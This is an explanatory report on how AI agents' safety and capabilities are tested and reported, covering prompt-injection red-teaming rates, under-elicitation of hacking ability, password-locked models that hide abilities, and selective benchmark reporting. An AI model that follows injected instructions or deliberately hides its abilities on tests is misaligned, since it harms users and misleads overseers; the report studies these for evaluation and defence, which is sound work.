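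This is a good reason not to read a 57% rate as the chance that a customer's coding agent will be hijacked, but a weaker reason to rely on static tests. CAISI's attacks worked in environments that the testers had not designed them for. One defence that Nasr and colleagues studied depended on the attacker not knowing how it worked, yet 76% of attacks succeeded without that knowledge and 95% with it. An attacker can also use a private account to practise on a widely sold agent, where failed attempts don't alert any victim.

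Attacks could also succeed more often than they did in the competition. Its rates average the results of beginners and experts, while a skilled attacker can reuse whatever works best. GPT-Red's results suggest that the human participants missed many attacks that would have succeeded on GPT-5.1. The competition also didn't allow attackers to influence an agent gradually over several turns.

Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can easily repeat the attack. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If an attack has a 0.1% chance of success each time an agent reads it, sending it once to each of 100,000 inboxes whose owners use such agents would compromise about 100 of them.

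### Should testers publish the attacks?

Publishing successful attacks lets outsiders check a reported rate, but it also lets attackers use them. Gray Swan released the competition's software and scenarios, along with 95 attacks that had succeeded against an open Qwen model but no closed model. It keeps most of the other attacks private and offers to run the full benchmark for others. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute receive all the data, and CAISI plans to use it to improve its own tests, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

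Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could misuse their methods but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous. Without strong public tests, developers may deploy defences that only appear to work, and real attackers may be the first to discover the weaknesses. Publishing the attacks can also contaminate the test if developers train their models on them.

A developer can explain most of what determines the rate without revealing any attack. Anthropic's September card gives the number of scenarios and attempts, how Gray Swan selected the attacks, and the share of requests that went to a fallback model. It also describes in general terms the models that Shade practised on. Readers can tell from these details that Opus 5's 2.0% and 4.8% come from different tests, but they would need results for the original 28 scenarios to know how much of the increase came from the new scenarios.

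## Can a weak test setup make an agent look less dangerous than it is?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has found that limiting a model to few tokens can hide much of its hacking ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that the leading models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million.

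Under-elicitation means testing a model in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability. On a test of dangerous ability, such as hacking or automated AI research, this makes the model look safer than it is, and a model that stays below a danger threshold may not need costly safeguards. Developers may under-elicit without meaning to, because the cheapest way to run a test is with a plain scaffold, a single attempt and a small budget.

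### What a sound danger test needs

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, wrote guidelines for avoiding under-elicitation, which is when a test shows less than a model can do (METR, 2024). The goal is to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its training, prompts and tools. METR gives three reasons for not testing the model exactly as it is: someone may steal or retrain it, users will try many ways of prompting it, and a developer could have adjusted it to fail the particular tasks in the test.

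The tester should give the model the best available scaffold and train it at least to follow instructions and use tools. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester should use the one that scores highest. The tester then improves the setup on a set of practice tasks, runs the real test, and reads the transcript of every run that fell short. METR sorts the failures into three groups:

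- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and are easy to fix. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or a bug that cuts off the task instructions. The tester fixes the problem and reruns the task, continues from the point of failure, or counts the run as a success.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as a misunderstanding of a difficult technical concept. The tester tries to reduce them on the practice tasks but leaves them in the final score.
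- Tradeoffs come from habits that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent may check each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The tester can treat these as spurious, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept those that remain.

Suppose an agent solves 30 of 100 tasks, and 20 of its failures are refusals or crashes. If the tester reruns those 20 and the agent solves half of them, the score rises to 40%. If the tester instead counts all 20 as successes, the score rises to 50%, the highest that fixing the refusals and crashes could produce.

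Correcting only the failures biases a score upwards, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is usually more harmful than one that is too high. METR therefore says testers should never use their discretion over reruns and exclusions in a way that lowers the total. METR also acknowledges that the method will overestimate a model if testers mistake real failures for spurious ones.

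To avoid refusals, developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have not trained to turn down harmful requests. But this version may have its own weaknesses. Anthropic used one when experts tested Claude Mythos 5.1's knowledge of biology, and suspects that it showed some scientific weaknesses more strongly than the released model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the released model, but says the difference modestly reduced its confidence in the assessment.

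METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, one trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure fails to uncover the ability, it could miss one in a real test too. Finally, METR recommends that the testers declare that they know of no easy way to greatly improve the score, and that ideally another team then try to improve it. METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and called its recommendations informed guesses.

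### How hacking success grows with the token budget

Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely changed the result of a hacking test, because agents got stuck early. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how this changed. AISI and the security company Irregular ran older and newer models on their private tasks with unusually large budgets. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

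AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If p(B) is the success rate with budget B, then

p(B) ≈ p(B₀) + b × log₂(B/B₀),

where B₀ is a smaller budget and b is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points for each. The pattern must end somewhere, since a success rate can't exceed 100%, but a tester who stops at 2 million tokens cannot see where.

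McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain how to plot success rate against token budget without running a separate test for every budget. They let each run continue up to a high cap and record how many tokens the agent had used when it first solved the task. The success rate at any smaller budget is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. This assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap.

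McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested ten models on 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the agent has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. All ten were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens, but the bar for "improving" was low. They counted a model as improving if its success rate rose by about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget, equivalent to 1 point per tenfold increase. With five runs per task, two late successes out of 355 runs would be enough. The success rates had therefore not levelled off completely, but the result doesn't show how much higher they would go.

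Outside hacking, the benefit of a larger budget varied widely. The table shows the average gain across six models when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the largest budget that testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | New budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
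| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Scores on the coding benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual token budgets were already large. On HealthBench, even a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

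A fixed token budget also affects the apparent speed of progress. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low cap cuts off the hardest tasks first, and newer models gain more from a higher one. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the length of hacking task they could handle grew about 60% more steeply when it allowed 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. AISI keeps the lower cap in some tests to compare models. Without the lower cap, success rates on its tasks were too high to calculate a time limit, so the 14-hour estimate is probably rough.

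### Do METR's own scaffolds hold models back?

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, mostly in coding and research, and calls this the model's time horizon. It normally uses two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Triframe prompts the model for advice, generates several possible actions, has further copies of the model rate them, and carries out the highest-rated one. Some readers suspected that commercial coding tools would make the same models perform better.

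METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for either tool. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR looked for spurious failures before accepting these results. It found that the grader had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs. It also raised Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, which barely changed the time horizon. Some of the remaining failures may have occurred because these tools, which people normally use interactively, were running without a user. GPT-5 in Codex, for instance, often ended a run by offering more help.

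The comparison covers two models from 2025, and METR thinks better prompting in the commercial scaffolds could moderately improve their results. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, which may suit the Codex scaffold better. It doubts this model would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would matter in an assessment of danger.

In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr discusses RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended machine learning research tasks. An agent's score on these tasks usually levels off as a single attempt gets longer, but the best score keeps improving with more attempts. The agent can often see its own score during the task, so a scaffold could make several attempts and submit the best one without outside help.

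A long time limit doesn't help if the agent stops early. PostTrainBench gives agents 10 hours to improve a small language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after 2 to 4 hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher.

### How Anthropic tested one model for both purposes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports results on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, which Anthropic ran in its own scaffold, Claude Code. For ExploitBench, which measures hacking ability, Anthropic used the benchmark's standard scaffold instead of one designed for Claude, and limited each run to 300 turns.

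In ExploitBench, the agent tries to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, it can earn up to 16 flags, for steps that range from causing a crash to running any code it chooses. Half of the runs were single uninterrupted attempts, in which Mythos 5.1 earned an average of 11.80 flags. In the other half, the scaffold prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped before fully succeeding, and the average was 12.61. Across both halves, the model achieved full control in 222 of 410 runs.

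The standard scaffold makes it easier to compare models from different companies. But Anthropic did not report an ExploitBench result in Claude Code, its usual product scaffold, so readers can't tell whether the model would have been more dangerous with it. METR's comparison suggests the difference may be small, but it covered other models and tasks.

Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities were thorough in other ways. Anthropic switched off the safeguards for the hacking tests and reported the effect of telling the agent to keep trying. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, it gave results for both two-hour and six-hour time limits.

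The scoring rule can matter as much as the setup, as one biology test shows. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. To reach Anthropic's higher warning level, the model's average score had to exceed the score of the best of 57 human participants. For prediction, its average did not reach that level, but one of its eight attempts did. Someone misusing the model could also make eight attempts, but would find it hard to tell which was best without laboratory measurements.

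Anthropic did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many of them. It relied more on its staff's experience of working with the model and on measures of how fast its research was progressing. It did run CoBench, in which the model must find the causes of real problems Anthropic's engineers had solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, possibly because it ended its investigations sooner, though Anthropic doubts that this had a large effect on the score.

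### Critics of developers' danger tests

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found signs of under-elicitation at several companies. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same part. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the reported improvement between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman objected that the company did not explain why.

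Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, based on single attempts. When it later recalculated the result to allow several attempts, the score rose to about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave their models one attempt at such tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists one developer that allowed 12 attempts at hacking tasks but often only one at tests of self-improvement.

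Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were visible, so they don't show how common the problem is. Developers' reports gave outsiders little information about test setups. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed reports available, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave a well-developed list of the conditions used to elicit the model's abilities.

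Better elicitation doesn't help if the developer draws the wrong conclusion from the result. Stein-Perlman's main criticism was that companies reported strong results, some of them at or above expert level, without explaining why these still indicated safety. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) made a related objection in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk as "low" and said it was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy.

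### When is a limited budget justified?

The right budget depends on whom the developer is worried about. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results with small budgets show what people with few resources could do, while results with large budgets show what a well-funded group could do. A developer concerned about amateurs could therefore have good reason to use a small budget, as long as it doesn't present the result as the model's maximum ability.

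In hacking, though, even the large budgets are affordable. AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per run, an agent that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. The cost per success usually falls as the budget grows, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is a reasonable guide to how much to allow in a test.

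An attacker can improve an agent's performance by raising its token budget, which takes no technical expertise. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated attacks on computer networks, performance improved by up to 59%.

A test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In half of their non-hacking runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. With this feedback, repeated tries added 25.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9.3 without it. A hacker can often see at once whether an attack has worked, but someone trying to make a biological weapon has no answer key to check the model's answers against. Anthropic says even expert researchers struggle to get the most scientific help out of a model.

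The target can also be unrealistically easy. Mythos 5.1 produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials against part of the Firefox browser, but the test left out the sandbox and other defences that protect Firefox users.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer control the scaffold, the budget or the safeguards, and anyone with the means can retrain the model. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore trained versions of it as an adversary might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that on biology tests these versions were at best marginally ahead of existing open models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI had asked only for improvements it could make within 14 business days, so the review did not cover what an attacker could achieve with more time.

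## Which results do developers leave unpublished?

Most developers of AI agents publish no safety results for the agent itself. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer withheld a bad result or never ran the test. The best evidence that developers test several versions and show only the best one comes from chat models, because an outside organisation hosted those tests.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

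In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates, then screened them. An agent had to carry out general, multi-step work with little supervision and be usable by the public without programming. It also had to attract wide interest, such as 10,000 online searches, or come from a prominent developer, such as one worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms.

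Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 fields for each agent, such as which model it runs on and whether anyone outside the company had tested its safety. Each researcher filled in the same fields for every agent, and a second person checked the entries. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents. Developers had four weeks to suggest corrections but sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

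The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives the number as 198, presumably because it used a different version of the data. Most of the gaps concern safety. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were empty (56%), compared with 92 of the other 1,110 (8%).

According to the AI Agent Index website, developers had published safety tests for only 4 of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also make the underlying model. Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, runs on its own once given a task, but the Index's researchers found no safety evaluation, outside test or benchmark score for it. HubSpot reported that security specialists had tried to break into its Breeze agents,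 but it did not publish the methods or results.

Staufer and colleagues conclude that developers document their agents' capabilities far better than their safety. Much of this difference is in product descriptions, though, and the gap in published test results is smaller. Developers had published capability benchmarks for 9 of the 30 agents studied and internal safety results for 5, so most agents had neither.

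When a field is empty, the developer may still have tested the agent and kept the results private, or published them in a language other than English or Mandarin. The researchers wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. One of the eight safety fields covers known security incidents, and a gap there could mean that nobody has reported any.

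### Choosing which benchmarks to show

A developer that has run a dozen benchmarks can leave some out of its launch table. Suppose two equally good models each win 6 of 12 benchmarks. If each developer reports its model's six wins and only two of its six losses, each table will show that developer's model leading on 6 of 8. Every number is correct, but a reader who sees only one table will think that developer's model is better.

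There are also good reasons to drop a benchmark. GPT-5.2 scored 100% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, so no later model could improve on it, and OpenAI left it out of the tables for GPT-5.4. Contamination and faulty tasks are good reasons too. But a benchmark can be flawed and unflattering at the same time, which makes the developer's motive hard to judge. OpenAI's coding results show the difficulty:

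| Announcement | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 80.0%, in the summary table | 55.6%, in the summary table |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Not reported | 56.8%, in the results table |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | Not reported | 57.7%, in the summary table |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not reported | 58.6%, in the text and a later table |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gave scores for both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but showed only SWE-Bench Pro in a chart. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) dropped the SWE-bench Verified score, and OpenAI explained that SWE-Bench Pro covers four programming languages instead of one and is more resistant to contamination. OpenAI published its full argument against SWE-bench Verified 18 days later. GPT‑5.2 had scored 80.0% on that benchmark, slightly below the best published score of 80.9%,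 so OpenAI was dropping a test on which it did not lead. However, it presented evidence of contamination in its own model as well as its rivals'.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced a new industry high on SWE-Bench Pro. By April, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was ahead with 64.3%, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) left the benchmark out of its summary table. The table did include Expert-SWE, an internal OpenAI benchmark with no scores for other companies' models. Anthropic's higher SWE-Bench Pro score appeared in a table near the end of the announcement. According to Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5*, OpenAI added a note about evidence that models had memorised parts of the benchmark, while Anthropic published an analysis in which its lead held on cleaned subsets of the tasks.

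In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026) reported accusations that OpenAI did so because xAI's Grok 4.5 had just overtaken its model. But others had independently found faults in the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

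OpenAI's stated reason was therefore sound. Given the timing, though, it is unclear whether OpenAI would have examined the benchmark as closely if its own models had been winning. Vellum reports that by September, OpenAI's coding table for GPT-6 Astra included Terminal-Bench 4.0 and DeepSWE.

OpenAI featured Terminal-Bench 2.0 in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3%. In March, GPT-5.4 scored 75.1%, and OpenAI left the benchmark out of the summary table but kept it in the full results. In April, GPT-5.5 scored 82.7%, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 became the first row of the summary. Flaws in the benchmark can't as easily explain the March omission, because a developer would not normally bring back a saturated or contaminated test a month later. OpenAI may have left it out partly because it presented GPT-5.4 mainly as a model for professional work, but the March summary did include another coding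 benchmark.

OpenAI explained some omissions in its GPT-5.2 announcement. It left out 40 of the 237 tasks in SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, because they did not run on its systems. It also excluded the airline part of τ²-bench because of unreliable grading. The benchmark's maintainers have corrected airline tasks, which supports that reason. GPT-5.2 scored 98.7% on the telecom part and 82.0% on the retail part. OpenAI left the retail part out of its results table for GPT-5.4 but kept the telecom part.

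### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is the best-documented case of developers privately testing several variants of a model. It concerns chat models, not agents. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their matches. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A, ignoring ties, is

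1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 11 points to winning 51.6%.

The researchers combined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected a sample of contests from the site to look for unreleased models. Between January and March 2025, they found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that read images. The site did not publish the scores of variants that developers chose not to release.

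To find out how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which ran the site, pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer can benefit from noise by keeping the higher score. With intervals of about ±21 points, each score has a standard error of about 11, so the higher of the two scores will be about 6 points too high on average.

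The two sides disagreed more sharply about larger numbers of variants. In their summary, the researchers report that testing 10 variants in a simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more variants should produce a larger gain. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

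LMArena also argued that the bias disappears as new users vote. If the site pools the old and new votes, a bias of b points after V votes shrinks to roughly

b × V / (V + F)

after F new ones. An 11-point bias from 3,000 votes would therefore fall to about 5.5 points after another 3,000. New votes correct for luck, but they don't remove the advantage of having tried several variants that really differ in quality. LMArena considers that advantage legitimate because it helps developers find their best model. The researchers consider it unfair to developers who submit only one.

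The researchers and LMArena also disagreed about which developers had known that they could test models privately. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only certain developers knew. LMArena replied that its rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part. But it promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules had not made this clear. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the site.

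The site, now called Arena, has changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, says the site marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. The site also publishes a list of retired models. But developers can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its test is complete. Arena has not adopted the researchers' main recommendation, to publish every score permanently.

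Agent developers could select among variants in the same way. But they usually run benchmarks on their own computers, so outsiders have no comparable record of how many variants they tested.

### Unfavourable results that developers published

Developers do publish some results that make their products look worse. The full tables in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* show that the new model did worse than an older one on both Terminal-Bench and FinanceAgent. On FinanceAgent, a test of financial work, it scored 56.0%, compared with GPT-5.2's 59.5%.

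OpenAI also corrected a comparison in a way that made GPT-5.4 look less impressive. It originally reported 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex on OSWorld-Verified, which tests how well a model can operate a computer. With a new setting that preserved the full resolution of screenshots, the older model scored 74.0%. OpenAI used the higher score in its summary table, which reduced GPT-5.4's apparent gain from 10.3 points to 1.0.

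Developers also report safety regressions in system cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2-Codex compares how often it and the previous Codex model avoided producing prohibited content in a set of difficult conversations. The rate fell from 92.0% to 89.7% for illicit content and from 97.2% to 90.8% for erotic content, so the failure rate for erotic content more than tripled, from 2.8% to 9.2%. OpenAI described the two models as generally on par. It also said it had built the test from cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

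It isn't always clear whether a result is unfavourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a perfect score on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Because the model might have already seen the benchmark's older software flaws, OpenAI also built a version from flaws that people had found in the previous three months. The score fell to 39%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is worse for a company selling security tools but more reassuring to anyone worried about how much the model could help a hacker.

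## Can scores from different announcements be compared?

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all announced new models in the first week of September 2026. Each developer published a score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks: 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3. These scores do not come from a single test, so they do not form one leaderboard. The top three are too close to rank, and Fable 5.1's lower score may partly reflect how Anthropic ran the benchmark.

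### Who ran DeepSWE?

The DeepSWE benchmark has 113 tasks. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that people wrote its problems and tests instead of taking them from existing repairs. The company Datacurve runs a public leaderboard on which every model uses the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Scaffold | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic, average of five trials | Not stated | None listed in the system card |
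| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | Apparently Google with Datacurve | Apparently mini-SWE-agent | Datacurve's leaderboard |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI, best result at any effort setting | Not stated | Not stated |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta, at max effort | mini-SWE-agent | Datacurve's leaderboard |

The details for Meta come from Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), which summarises Meta's methodology. Two days after the launch, Muse Spark 1.3 was not yet on Datacurve's leaderboard, where Gemini 3.8 Flash had 74%. Vellum reports that Google ran a separate DeepSWE chart with Datacurve, so Google's 73.7% is probably the leaderboard result before rounding.

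Marie describes the developers' comparison tables as composites that combine new test results with scores from other sources. For example, OpenAI's table repeats Anthropic's three Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam. It also lists Fable 5.1 at 67.4% on DeepSWE, the same score as in Anthropic's system card.

Even scores in the same row of a table can come from different sources. Marie found that OpenAI had used Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 4.0 results for Claude models, including 42.0% for Fable 5. OpenAI's page now lists 44.5% for Fable 5, the same as the public leaderboard, but still lists Anthropic's 55.8% for Fable 5.1. The improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is therefore 11.3 points in OpenAI's table and 13.8 in Anthropic's.

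Rounding creates smaller differences. Meta lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0% on DeepSWE, while OpenAI lists them at 73.7% and 72.7%. The leaderboard displays whole percentages, so Meta probably compared its own unrounded score with rounded ones.

### Which DeepSWE gaps are larger than chance?

A benchmark is a sample of the tasks its creators could have written. If an agent has a score of p on N tasks, and each task counts as solved or unsolved in one run, the standard error is

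√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.74 × 0.26 / 113) ≈ 4.1 percentage points.

This includes both the choice of tasks and the randomness of a single run. Averaging over K runs reduces only the second part. If m is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task i, the standard error becomes

√((p(1 − p) − m(1 − 1/K))/N).

With m = 0.1, for example, five runs lower the standard error to about 3.2 points, and an unlimited number would lower it only to 2.9. Anthropic saw this on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has only 70 tasks. Each model had a success rate of either at least 80% or at most 20% on about two-thirds of the tasks, so most of the uncertainty came from the choice of tasks and remained even after 10 or more trials per task.

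If two models each score about 74% on separate samples of 113 tasks, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √2 × 4.1, or 5.8 points. The difference would have to exceed about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the DeepSWE gaps is that large.

But the four models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison more precise. An unusually hard set of tasks lowers every model's score, so part of the error cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends analysing the difference on each question instead of comparing only the averages. Suppose model A alone solves a share b of the tasks and model B alone solves a share c. For one run of each model, the standard error of the difference is

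√((b + c − (b − c)²)/N).

The developers' announcements do not give b and c, but the formula shows how similar the models' results would have to be for each gap to count as significant:

| Models compared | Gap | Gap in tasks | Largest share of tasks on which they could disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 and Fable 5.1 | 8.0 points | 9.0 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 | 6.7 points | 7.6 | 14% |
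| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Fable 5.1 | 6.3 points | 7.1 | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.7 points | 1.9 | Never significant |
| Muse Spark 1.3 and GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 points | 1.5 | Never significant |
| GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.4 points | 0.5 | Never significant |

With single runs, the gaps among the top three could not be statistically significant, even if the higher-scoring model solved every task the other did and one or two more. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says its model "outperforms most larger frontier models" on DeepSWE, but Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is one point, or about one task, which is also too small to be significant with single runs.

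The evidence on Fable 5.1 is less clear. In Liu and Han's experiment, swapping the model changed the outcome of 26% of hard SWE-bench tasks. If outcomes on DeepSWE differed that often, none of Fable 5.1's three gaps would be significant in single runs. However, Anthropic averaged five trials, and Datacurve also repeats its runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives an example in which pairing the results and averaging repeated runs reduces the standard error of a difference to 1 or 2 points. If the same were true here, the 6.3-to-8.0-point gaps would be significant, but the gaps among the top three would still be too small to be.

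*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the older Fable 5 scored 70% on Datacurve's leaderboard in June, while Anthropic reports 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Even a significant gap between these scores would not show that Fable 5.1 is the weaker model, because they come from different testers and Anthropic may have used a different setup. Anthropic also found that some of DeepSWE's hidden tests rejected valid solutions, for example because Fable 5.1 had added checks on the input.

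Published error margins can also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. The true standard errors would then be 1.7 to 2.5 times the published ones.

### Fresh runs and borrowed scores

A developer testing its own new model can choose the scaffold, prompt and effort setting to suit that model. It may then compare the result with older scores or those from a leaderboard that uses one scaffold for every model. In May 2026, for example, Google DeepMind ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on SWE-Bench Pro five times in an internal version of Antigravity, its own coding scaffold, and generally took rivals' scores from their developers. Those developers may have tuned their runs too, but Google could not ensure the same conditions for every model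 by copying their scores.

Differences in the instructions given to models can favour the new model, as in OpenAI's results on FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalises unrequested edits. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity" and follow the repository's conventions. Anthropic had left a similar instruction out of its reported test of Fable 5.1. On the larger version of the benchmark, OpenAI therefore compared Astra's score of 64.5% with the instruction to Fable 5.1's score of 63.6% without it. OpenAI printed the instruction in a footnote and said that it resembled the one in Codex and that its wording had not been optimised for the benchmark. Even so, the 0.9-point difference can't be attributed to the models alone.

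OpenAI reports a model's highest score across the effort settings tested. This slightly favours a model that OpenAI tested at several settings over a rival whose score came from only one.

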